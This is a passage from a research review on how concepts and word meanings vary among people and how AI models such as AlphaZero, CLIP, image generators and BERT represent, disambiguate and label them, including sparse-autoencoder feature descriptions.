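The comparisons so far treat all speakers of a language as one group. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked how many versions of a common concept exist among people who use the same word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two other animals or politicians was more similar to it, for example a whale or a penguin. There were 36 such pairs, each shown twice. People also guessed how many out of 100 others would agree with each choice.

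The repeats matter because people might disagree just through carelessness. They gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so most had a stable view.

To count the versions, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Its prior favors few groups. If n people have already been placed, the next person has a prior probability of x/(n + 1) of joining a group of x people and 1/(n + 1) of starting a new group. The model then combines this prior with people's answers. Marti and colleagues set how much members of a group may differ so that two answers drawn from the same group to the same question would match 88% of the time. In effect, two people count as having the same concept if their answers differ about as much as one person's answers differ on a second try.

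With the full sample, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The sample was about 90 people per word, so rarer versions could have escaped it. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and Marti and colleagues borrowed their solution. If S groups appear among n people, with f₁ groups of one person and f₂ groups of two, the basic estimate of the total is

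S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Many groups with only one member suggest that more groups remain unseen. For example, if 90 people form 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimated total is about 14 groups. The study used a refined form of the formula behind this estimate and got roughly 5 to 50 versions per word. Its abstract summarizes this wide range as "at least ten to thirty".

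The chance that two random people fall into the same group is easier to interpret, because rare versions hardly affect it. It was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people one meets will have a measurably different concept. This holds for all the politicians and for many of the animals, but at the top of the range most pairs of people did share a concept. (They also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% by word. That can't be the plain share of matching answers. With only two options, random pairs from a large group will match on at least about half the questions.)

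People were largely unaware of the differences. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and their estimates rose only for the questions with the highest agreement. Most people who gave an answer that almost nobody else chose still believed they were in the majority.

A second experiment used a different method and gave similar counts. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and another 1,000 people each answered yes or no to whether 105 of these adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The model gave 6 to 11 versions of each animal concept and 6 to 16 of each politician. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular, because people who disagree about whether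 seals are graceful may have the same idea of a seal and different ideas of "graceful".

The finding that differences exist is more reliable than the exact counts. If people vary gradually, for instance in how much they care about habitat compared with appearance, a model that can only form groups will split that variation into groups, and the number of groups will depend on the model's settings. The experiment could also detect only differences that its questions covered, so more questions might have revealed more versions.

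A label for clear cases can be safe even when the concepts behind it vary from person to person. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would still pick out the same birds as penguins. Marti and colleagues cite older work by the linguist William Labov on cups and bowls, in which people disagreed more about odd shapes than about typical ones. Variation matters more when someone compares a model's whole pattern of similarities with "the human concept". The human pattern is usually an average over many people, and it may not match how any of them thinks. A model that departs from the average may still agree well with some of them.

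People can also agree on the concept but use different words for it. *Naming in a multilingual context* reports how speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, named 663 pictures. On average, about 91% gave a name for the intended concept, but only 71% gave the most common name for it. About a quarter of the pictures had a single name, and some had as many as seven. A list with one label per picture would therefore have missed the words that many participants used for things they recognised.

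### Teaching chess concepts that have no name

In these experiments, somebody always had a word for the thing being studied, but in chess there may be concepts that nobody has named. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had still formed many concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

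AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with a worse line it had considered. They assumed that a plan has a reason behind it, and that this reason shows up as a direction in the network's activity. To find the direction v, they solved this problem:

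minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the direction v is present. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising keeps v simple, with most of its entries at zero. A v of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so some margin between the two sides is also necessary. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several worse ones, partly to reduce the risk that v would mix unrelated concepts.

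The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the system had learned late in its training. Two filters then removed most of the resulting directions, which were useless for teaching either because players already knew the idea or because it applied to only one position.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it also explained the preferred line. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained this student on some of them and tested it on the rest. If the concept was real and useful, the student should improve on positions it had never seen. Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from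 AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of patterns:

novelty = error with patterns from human games − error with patterns from AlphaZero's games

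They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games fit it better than patterns from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. "Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so a human player may already have had the idea.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

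| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

All four improved, and the combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores went up on eight, stayed the same on three and went down on two. If each of those ten changes had been equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight increases and two decreases with that average imply a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The gain is probably not due to chance in which puzzles came up, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error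 suggests.

The bigger problem is that the cause of the improvement is unclear. The student networks had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the grandmasters had none. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely in players this strong, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have settled the matter, though there are few world champions to recruit. The study is, as Schut and colleagues call it, a proof of concept. It can show that some very strong players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after seeing examples, but not how often such teaching would work or whether weaker players could learn the same things.

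In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to advance the pawns in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. A grandmaster called the plan "not natural". The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

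The researchers tried to describe what these puzzles have in common but said it isn't immediately clear. Yet the player improved. If the improvement came from learning the concept, people can learn to use a grouping from examples even when neither they nor their teachers can say what it is. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) presents the study as evidence of concepts that were "alien, but learnable". "Alien" is a strong word here, because the players already knew the separate strategies and were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them.

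### New names for old and new objects

Unlike the chess players, who had examples but no word, a child learning to talk often hears a new word that could refer to several things. In a classic experiment by Ellen Markman and Gwyneth Wachtel, children saw a cup and an unfamiliar object, and a researcher asked them to "show me the dax". Most picked the unfamiliar object. Psychologists call this tendency to expect one name per object mutual exclusivity. It is only a preference, because children must eventually accept that the same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and a mammal. It also limits how many names an object has, not how many meanings a word has, so "crane" can mean both a bird and a machine without violating it.

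Simple neural networks don't have this tendency by default. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, trained more than 400 small networks on 90 made-up words, each paired with exactly one object. They then tested the networks on ten new words. Ten objects still had no name, so a learner who had noticed the pattern would have chosen among those. Almost all the networks strongly favoured objects that already had names.

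Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, showed that the remedy can be quite small. Some of their networks learned by making objects compete for each word. Given a new word and three objects, one of them new, these networks chose the new one 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Without retraining them, the researchers then changed the rule for choosing. The new rule picked the object for which a speaker would be most likely to use the word, rather than the object most similar to the word. This rules out a familiar object, because the speaker would have used its familiar name. Accuracy rose to 80%.

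Modern models that take both images and text already know names for most everyday objects. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would accept new ones. Its Novel Visual References Dataset contains 19,176 images based on 90 objects, each with an invented name. Thirty of the objects are familiar, such as a chair called "blomwich", 30 are hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resemble nothing that exists. The researchers altered each object in 11 ways, including changing its colour, texture or shape and removing parts, in up to 20 steps of increasing severity. They tested five models, all small or older by the standards of late 2026: Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

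In one task, a model saw an object with its invented name among four other captioned pictures, then had to complete a caption for an altered version of the object. All five models used the invented name least for familiar objects and most for wholly new ones, with hybrids in between. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use the ordinary names.

This looks like mutual exclusivity, and Tür and colleagues draw the comparison. But people didn't do this task, so nobody knows whether they would have been more willing than the models to write "blomwich" under a chair. The caption was also meant to give the best description of the image, and "chair" is a good one. The result shows that an ordinary name competes with a new one, but not that the models failed to learn the new one.

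In a rating task that compared models directly with people, thirty native English speakers saw an original object next to an altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same invented name. Each person rated 80 pairs and each pair had three raters, for 2,400 judgments in total. The models answered the same question, and their ratings largely agreed with people's. For both, added or missing parts and deformed shapes counted most against sharing a name, while a new background hardly mattered. Across all the alterations, the correlation between a model's ratings and people's ranged from .74 for Idefics3 to .92 for GPT-4o mini.

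They disagreed about where to stop. Halfway through the sequence, people's ratings for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3, which means that they rejected the name. Most models were still between 4 and 6. People also treated familiar and new objects differently. By the last step they rated altered versions of new objects a full two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models rated them all much the same. (The images are imperfect. When Tür and colleagues checked 100 pairs from the more elaborate alterations, 18 had something wrong with them. But people and models saw the same images.)

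Tür and colleagues suggest that people believe a familiar kind of thing has an underlying identity that stays the same when its appearance changes. A simpler explanation is that people have seen thousands of chairs and know how much chairs vary, but have seen only one example of the new object. Either way, people's willingness to extend a name depends on what they know about the kind of thing it names. The models seem to rely mainly on how similar the two pictures look.

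Part of the difference may come from how models answer rating questions rather than from their concepts. The researchers showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. Its most common answer was 3, a mild "no", but in 30% of cases it answered 6, a clear "yes". Each human participant had seen five unrelated pairs as an attention test, and none failed. For Qwen2-VL at least, a high rating is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what the new word refers to.

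## Tests of models on words with several meanings

An image classifier often receives only a class name, without the context that tells people which meaning applies. Researchers have therefore given models ambiguous words with little or no context, recorded which meaning the models matched, and then added context to see how much it helped.

### One embedding for two senses

CLIP gives the word "crane" on its own a single embedding, which may lie between the two senses or close to the one that was more common in training. The table shows both cases with invented embeddings, each made of three numbers that stand for wading birds, building sites and everything else. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Every embedding here has a length of 1, so the similarity between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The similarity between the evenly mixed label and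 the close-up of the bird is .71 × 1 + .71 × 0 + 0 × 0 = .71.

| Photograph | "crane", even mixture (.71, .71, 0) | "crane", leaning to the machine (.6, .8, 0) | "crane, a wading bird" (.96, .28, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, close up (1, 0, 0) | .71 | .60 | .96 |
| Bird, far away (.8, 0, .6) | .57 | .48 | .77 |
| Construction crane (0, 1, 0) | .71 | .80 | .28 |
| Dog (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who types "crane" to find the bird therefore gets pictures of the machine too. If the embedding mixes the two meanings evenly, the machine scores the same as the close-up of the bird and higher than the distant bird. If the embedding leans towards the machine, the machine scores higher than both. The dog never outranks either bird. A few extra words in the query move the embedding towards the bird, so both bird pictures rank first.

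*On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi, 2019), which predates CLIP, described how a word's embedding can lean towards one of its meanings. It studied models that must recognise a class from its name alone, without example pictures, using word embeddings learned from text. "Cairn" names both a stone memorial and a breed of dog, but its nearest neighbours among the word embeddings were about stones and monuments, so a model given "cairn" as the name of the dog class was in effect matching pictures to monuments. About half of the word labels in ImageNet also name some other concept in WordNet. In tests on groups of 100 classes, the models did much better on classes named by a word's main meaning than on classes named by a secondary one.

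Part of that gap comes from how Hascoet and colleagues identified a word's main meaning. They compared the word's embedding with the average embedding of each sense's related concepts. For "queen", the similarity was .23 for the aristocrat and −.04 for the chess piece, so the aristocrat counted as the main meaning. A secondary class was therefore one whose name had an embedding closer to another sense, whether or not people use the secondary sense less often. The result shows that accuracy is much lower when the embedding is misplaced in this way, but it doesn't show that accuracy is always lower for rare senses.

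The other case, an average of the senses, would explain why Li and colleagues found names with several meanings harder to match to pictures. They also measured how much each name's embedding varied between Wikipedia sentences, and found a similar result with about 700 names per group. Their best combination of models placed 68% of names in the least variable third near the right pictures, but only 44% in the most variable third. This is only indirect evidence about polysemy, because a name's embedding can vary for reasons other than having several meanings.

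### Tracing false matches inside CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP for the causes of false matches. They trained an SAE with 30,000 features on the last block of the image network. If an image and a class name have similarity s, a feature's contribution is

R = s − s₀

where s₀ is the similarity that would remain with the feature switched off. (They estimated R from the slope of s, which is faster than switching off each feature in turn.)

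For each class, they first measured contributions in about 200 true images, which gave every feature an average μ and a standard deviation σ. They then took images from other classes that scored high on the class name anyway, and calculated

z = (R − μ)/σ

A z above 3 marks a feature that contributes far more to the false match than it normally does for that class. A feature for steel girders, for example, should contribute little to true images of the bird but a lot when an image of a construction crane scores high on "crane". The researchers inspected the flagged features by hand and found more than 220 failures of four kinds.

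The researchers measured how serious the failures were by the chance that a random true image scores higher than a random wrong one, where guessing gives .5. They calculated this once against the images that had caused the failure and once against images from unrelated classes. In the crane example, the evenly mixed label would get 1 against the dog but only .25 against the machine, because one bird ties with the machine (which counts as half) and the other scores lower.

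The next table shows the number of failures of each kind and the effect of two wording changes on the score against the misleading images. A template puts the name into a phrase such as "an image of a crane". The full class name includes the words that ImageNet lists after the first comma.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change with templates | Change with full class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +.020 | +.135 |
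| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | −.001 | +.060 |
| Writing visible in the image | 21 | +.063 | +.068 |
| Spurious cues, such as dataset artefacts | 57 | −.002 | −.001 |

A template barely helps because it leaves "crane" as ambiguous as before. The extra words in a full class name help ambiguous names most, and they don't help when the problem comes from a visual cue that happens to accompany the class. This pattern is expected if the problem with ambiguous classes lies in their names.

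Dreyer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on labelled images, using CLIP's image embeddings but no text. These classifiers handled ambiguous classes much better than the text labels did, though they relied more on spurious cues. So the image network largely separates the crane that is a bird from the crane that is a machine, but the single text embedding for "crane" loses the difference.

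Larger versions of CLIP scored better against both misleading and unrelated images, but still made errors. The improvement may look bigger than it is because the researchers collected the test cases from the failures of one of the smaller versions. Almost any other version would probably do somewhat better on that version's worst cases. The counts also don't give a failure rate, since the researchers were searching for failures.

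### Two senses in one picture

An image generator turns an embedding like CLIP's into a picture, and when a word is ambiguous, it sometimes draws both senses at once. Given only the word "beetle", one generator drew a Volkswagen in the form of an insect. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) call this homonym duplication, homonyms being words that share a form but have unrelated meanings. They gave 171 ambiguous words, one at a time, to 11 generators, and each generator made 50 pictures per word. More than 1,400 people then marked which of the listed senses the pictures showed.

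Depending on the generator, 2.9% to 7.0% of the pictures showed two or more senses, and larger generators did no better or worse than smaller ones. CogView 4 had the lowest rate, but this makes it look slightly better than it was, because a quarter of its pictures showed none of the listed senses.

The rate varied far more by word. Across all the generators it was 59.5% for "heel", 57.4% for "diamond" and 42.2% for "capital", but 2.5% for "crane", 0.5% for "bank" and zero for "temple". Some of the highest rates may not reflect mistakes, because a picture of a foot in a high-heeled shoe shows two kinds of heel, and a cut diamond can be diamond-shaped.

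Most pictures showed a single sense, and for some words nearly always the same one. "Bill" produced a person in 69% of the pictures, a banknote in 23% and a bird's bill in 0.4%. "Bat" never produced a baseball bat. This fits an embedding that leans towards one sense, but the embedding might also mix several senses, with the generator narrowing them to one while producing the picture.

Kaskov and colleagues then tried prompt expansion, in which a language model rewrites the single word as a sentence or two. For "bass", it described a fish leaping out of a lake at sunrise. With one generator, PixArt Alpha, duplication fell from 5.54% to 5.03% according to human raters and from 9.58% to 5.66% according to an automatic judge. The human ratings deserve more weight because the automatic ones correlated only weakly with them (.37 at best). By the human ratings, expansion hardly reduced duplication.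 It was far more effective at getting any listed sense into the picture. The share of pictures with exactly one sense rose from 64.8% to 84.3%, mostly because fewer showed none. Even with expanded prompts, PixArt Alpha drew two senses in 84% of its pictures for "cape" and 80% for "spring".

The language model had only the one word to work from, so it had to guess the sense, and a user who wanted a bass guitar would still get a fish. A second experiment therefore tested whether expansion helps when the user's meaning is known. It used Russian words that are clear in Russian but have ambiguous English translations. For example, Russian has separate words for a fingernail and a carpenter's nail, and both translate as "nail". The experiment covered 37 meanings of 17 English words.

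When a generator received only the translated word, half of its pictures showed the wrong sense. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because both Russian words lead to the same English prompt. For "nail", the generator always drew a fingernail, which was wrong every time for one Russian word and never for the other, giving an average of 50%.

When the language model expanded the Russian word before translation, the share of wrong senses fell to 22%, and duplication fell from 16.5% to 8.9%. For "ruler" in the sense of a leader, wrong pictures fell from 98% to 4%. But for the fingernail, they rose from 0% to 34%, so added context can also cause errors where there were none.

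### Picking one picture out of ten

In visual word sense disambiguation, a model receives an ambiguous word, a little context and several pictures, and must choose the picture that matches the intended meaning. For example, it may receive the word "bank", the context "bank erosion" and ten pictures, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The standard English test has 463 such items and comes from SemEval-2023, a research competition.

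Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, found that plain CLIP chose correctly in 73.2% of the competition's training items and 58.1% of its test items, without any tuning on either set. *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision*, a review of this research by Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka (2026), reports that the training items mostly use words with one meaning and the test items mostly use words with several. The 15-point gap is therefore a rough indication of how much ambiguity lowers accuracy even when there is a word or two of context, though the two sets may differ in other ways. The review also describes CLIP as biased towards common meanings and towards images that contain the written word.

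Bhattacharya and colleagues raised the test score to 62.2% by averaging the embeddings of several phrasings, such as "bank in the context of erosion" and "a photo of bank erosion", and by adding synonyms and altered copies of each picture. The phrasings helped most. In a separate comparison, they reached 62.5% alone, while the altered pictures alone reached 57.5%. Part of the gain may also come from the version of CLIP, since the finished system scored between 59.4% and 62.2% across the three versions tested. Systems that use large outside collections of meanings and images do much better, and the one that came first on the English test in 2023 reached 84%.

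Dictionary definitions seem an obvious source of context, but they can make matters worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues took the WordNet definition whose embedding was closest to the phrase and mixed it in:

new embedding = α × definition + (1 − α) × phrase

| Weight of the definition (α) | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% |
| .15 | 59.0% |
| .50 | 56.6% |
| .75 | 51.8% |
| 1 | 46.2% |

The small gain at .15 was not statistically significant. The losses probably occurred because the system often picked the wrong definition, which pulled the embedding towards the wrong sense. Adding translated prompts also lowered accuracy. Adding Spanish prompts lowered it from 57.9% to 55.1%, even though Spanish has separate words for the two kinds of bank, *banco* and *orilla*, which might have helped separate the senses. Adding German lowered it to 51.6%.

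Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that definitions help if a language model prepares them. The model reads a word's dictionary entries and its context, then writes one definition of the intended meaning, including details that a picture could show. For "mortar construction", it described a paste that hardens between building blocks, which rules out the weapon and the bowl. With Gemma3-12B, a model that takes both text and images, these definitions improved accuracy on nouns, verbs and names. Definitions that the language model wrote without a dictionary gave small and inconsistent gains.

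The two studies used different models and different definitions, so their results are hard to compare directly. But both results make sense if a definition helps only when it describes the intended meaning. CLIP may also gain less from dictionary definitions because it was trained on captions, which are seldom written that way.

Kwon and colleagues also turned each definition into yes-or-no questions about the objects, properties and actions in a picture, and chose the picture with the highest average probability of "yes". This raised accuracy on nouns and especially verbs, but lowered it on names. In 76% of the name errors they examined, the questions didn't distinguish between the candidate pictures. For example, "Is there a man in a suit?" would not distinguish between pictures of two politicians.

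### Right answers that ignore the word

A model can pick the right picture without using the ambiguous word. Kwon and colleagues tested this with verbs such as "serve", which can mean providing food or starting a point in tennis. Each item had a caption and ten photographs, some of which showed other senses of the same verb. When the correct photograph was the one described by the caption, CLIP, Gemma3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all scored 91–92%. All three still scored above 90% when the researchers replaced the verb with a vague phrase like "doing something", so the people and objects in the caption were enough to identify the photograph.

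The researchers then replaced the correct photograph with another that showed the same sense of the verb in a different scene.

| Model | Original photograph | New photograph | New photograph, verb removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91–92% | 59.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91–92% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

The three models did about equally well without the verb. Adding it raised CLIP's score by only 3.4 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by 33. So the newer models use the verb's meaning, while CLIP hardly does. The original photographs did not show this difference. The noun test could have the same problem, since "erosion" alone might identify the picture of a riverbank.

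The best score by any model on the verb test was 74.3%. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because in a check of 200 verb items, the majority choice of three people matched the official answer about 91% of the time. Newer models weren't always better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol on nouns, verbs and names.

*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design in which only the picture shows which meaning of the text is intended. It pairs the same sentence, such as "I'm going to the bank", with different pictures that require different answers, so a model that always chooses the most common meaning will get at least one wrong. The test has 1,278 items in Chinese, English and Malay. The 19 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, scored well below people.

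### Meanings that the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests use senses from a list, and the lists favour senses that are easy to tell apart. Kaskov and colleagues kept "mole", because a picture can clearly show either the animal or the mark on the skin. They dropped "cart", whose meanings include a small hand-pushed carrier and a horse-drawn vehicle, because people would struggle to say which one a picture showed. They also dropped "orange", because the fruit is also orange in colour. Hascoet and colleagues built an image-recognition test that left out classes named by a secondary meaning. This makes comparisons of recognition methods fairer, but it removes the cases in which a name leads to the wrong concept.

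The tests therefore mostly leave out closely related meanings, although these are common in ordinary language. The verb items come closest to testing them, and Wang and colleagues include some sentences that people can read either literally or figuratively.

Most of the evidence is also in English, and a word that is ambiguous in English may not be ambiguous in another language, as the Russian words for "nail" show. Even within English, Kaskov and colleagues had only rough estimates of how often people use each sense, so their data can't show whether a generator that draws "bill" as a person two thirds of the time matches common usage.

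## Studies that name the contents of neural networks

Other researchers start with the groupings a network has formed, rather than with lists of senses as in the tests of ambiguous words. They try to name every grouping, then see which ones they can't name and which ones get the same name.

### BERT's clusters and ready-made categories

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered word embeddings from BERT, an early Google language model that is tiny by today's standards, and named the clusters. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the model and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, after dropping grammatical words like "the" and words that appeared only once or more than ten times. BERT gives each occurrence its own embedding, which depends on the rest of the sentence, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine can land in different clusters.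 The researchers grouped the occurrences into 1,000 clusters per layer and named clusters from the last of the twelve layers.

Three annotators examined 279 of these clusters, chosen at random, along with the sentences the words came from. They found something in common among the words of 243 clusters (87%). Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some verdicts could have gone the other way. They needed 174 labels, many of them more specific than grammatical categories, such as soccer players or places in Germany. One cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that had nothing to do with women.

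The researchers also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories. They counted a cluster as a match if 90% of its words belonged to the category.

| Existing categories | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical roles | 87 |
| Types of phrase | 63 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
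| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared strings of letters | 20 |
| Word lists from psychology | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

A cluster can match in several rows, so the rows can't be added to get a total. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad categories, the share of clusters that matched rose from 30% to 50%.

The annotators did so much better than any ready-made set because they could invent labels as they went. A label can also match a cluster in the table without distinguishing it from other clusters. BERT had one cluster of decimal percentages and another of decimal sums of money, and both matched "cardinal number". There are only a few dozen part-of-speech tags, and 297 clusters matched one, so a typical tag must cover several clusters.

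Dalvi and colleagues sorted the clusters that matched no existing category into three kinds. Some combine existing categories, such as a cluster of verbs in several forms, or one that mixes singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Others fall outside the existing categories but still make sense to a reader, such as a cluster of compound words. The rest are uninterpretable.

Dalvi and colleagues give examples of each kind but don't count them. The annotators failed on 36 of 279 clusters, which suggests that the last kind makes up about 13% of clusters, or between 9% and 17% allowing for the sample size. Dalvi and colleagues leave open whether BERT has learned relations in these clusters that people can't grasp, and nothing in the study distinguishes that possibility from noise.

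A concept without a name can still be described. One of the researchers' examples is a group of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence. No English word or short phrase covers this group, but the annotators' scheme would describe it well by combining four labels.

### A hundred and one features called "plural nouns"

Most people who label features write two or three words for each one instead of stacking labels. With thousands of features to label, they end up reusing the same words, so several distinct features receive the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, and it can happen even when every description is accurate.

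McCann's evidence comes from labels that researchers wrote by hand for an earlier project, Sparse Feature Circuits. The labels cover 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. (McCann's figures for the two models add up to 747, and the single duplicate McCann mentions doesn't explain the difference.) The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appears on 101 features, at 18 places in the two models.

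To measure how much a label narrows things down, suppose someone picks one of N features at random and reveals only its label. With n_a for the number of features that have label a, the information the label carries about which feature it is, in bits, is

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

The first term is the uncertainty before the label is known, and the sum is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. For example, suppose there are eight equally likely features, so the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. Four are labeled "plural nouns", two "singular verbs", one "she" and one "he". Half the time the label is "plural nouns", which leaves four candidates (2 bits), and a quarter of the time it is "singular verbs", which leaves two (1 bit). The other two labels each identify a single feature. On average 1.25 bits of uncertainty remain, so the labels provide 1.75 bits of information.

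For the 722 real features, the initial uncertainty is 9.50 bits. The labels reduce it by 6.65 bits, to 2.85, which is like guessing among about seven features.

A vocabulary of k labels can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is 7.88 bits for 235 labels. Of the 2.85 missing bits, 1.62 were lost because the labellers had only 235 labels for 722 features, and the other 1.23 were lost because they used a few labels very often and most of them rarely. An SAE with 16,384 features needs at least that many different descriptions if each is to identify its feature, and some SAEs have millions of features.

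McCann also reports that the average label covers 3.07 features. This understates the problem because it is an average over labels, 129 of which apply to only one feature. Based on McCann's counts for the most common labels, a randomly chosen feature shares its label with at least 20 others on average.

A random sample of features would probably have a collision rate below 82.1%. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels in this sample are about singular and plural ("plural subjects", "promotes singular verbs"), and they cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. This suggests that many of the features came from work on how models make verbs agree with their subjects, which would naturally produce many features about plural nouns. McCann accepts that Gemma's labels collide more than Pythia's largely because so many of the Gemma features come from one area. However, McCann counts only labels that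 match letter for letter, which lowers the collision rate. For example, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels.

Some collisions may also be harmless. A model might carry the same information through several layers, and those features can reasonably share a name. But this doesn't explain why features at the same place share one. The 101 features are at 18 places, an average of between five and six per place, and ten features labelled "she" are all at one place.

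The labellers often knew that the short label was too short. They added notes to 70 features, and the notes on "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages and, in one case, the object position after a preposition, "not sure if spurious". The differences between these features could be described, but not in three words, so most of this is poor description rather than a shortage of names.

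### A score that compares a feature with its neighbours

The usual test of a description covers one feature at a time. A language model uses the description to guess which texts activate the feature, and the texts that don't are usually chosen at random. "Plural nouns" will score very well for any of the 101 features, since the model only has to separate texts with a certain kind of plural from random texts.

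McCann proves that two features with the same description and the same pattern of activity must get the same score. McCann calls the proof trivial, and its condition is very strict. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, no description of when they fire could separate them. The more useful observation is that the score never involves any other feature, so it can't show whether a description fits similar features equally well. The score may even reward vagueness, if a language model optimized for a high score learns to write descriptions that are true of a whole family of features.

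McCann's remedy is a discrimination score. For a feature f, it begins by finding the k features most similar to it, going by how often they fire on the same texts. For each neighbour g, it takes a text t⁺ on which f fires and g doesn't, and a text t⁻ on which g fires and f doesn't. A judge who knows only the description of f rates how likely f is to fire on each text. With J for this rating, the score is

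(1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. A description that separates f from all of them gets 1. One that fits f and its neighbours equally well gets about .5, the same as guessing. "Plural nouns" should score near .5 when the neighbour is another plural-noun feature, while "plural nouns in algebra" could do much better. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this costs roughly 32 times as much as an ordinary score.

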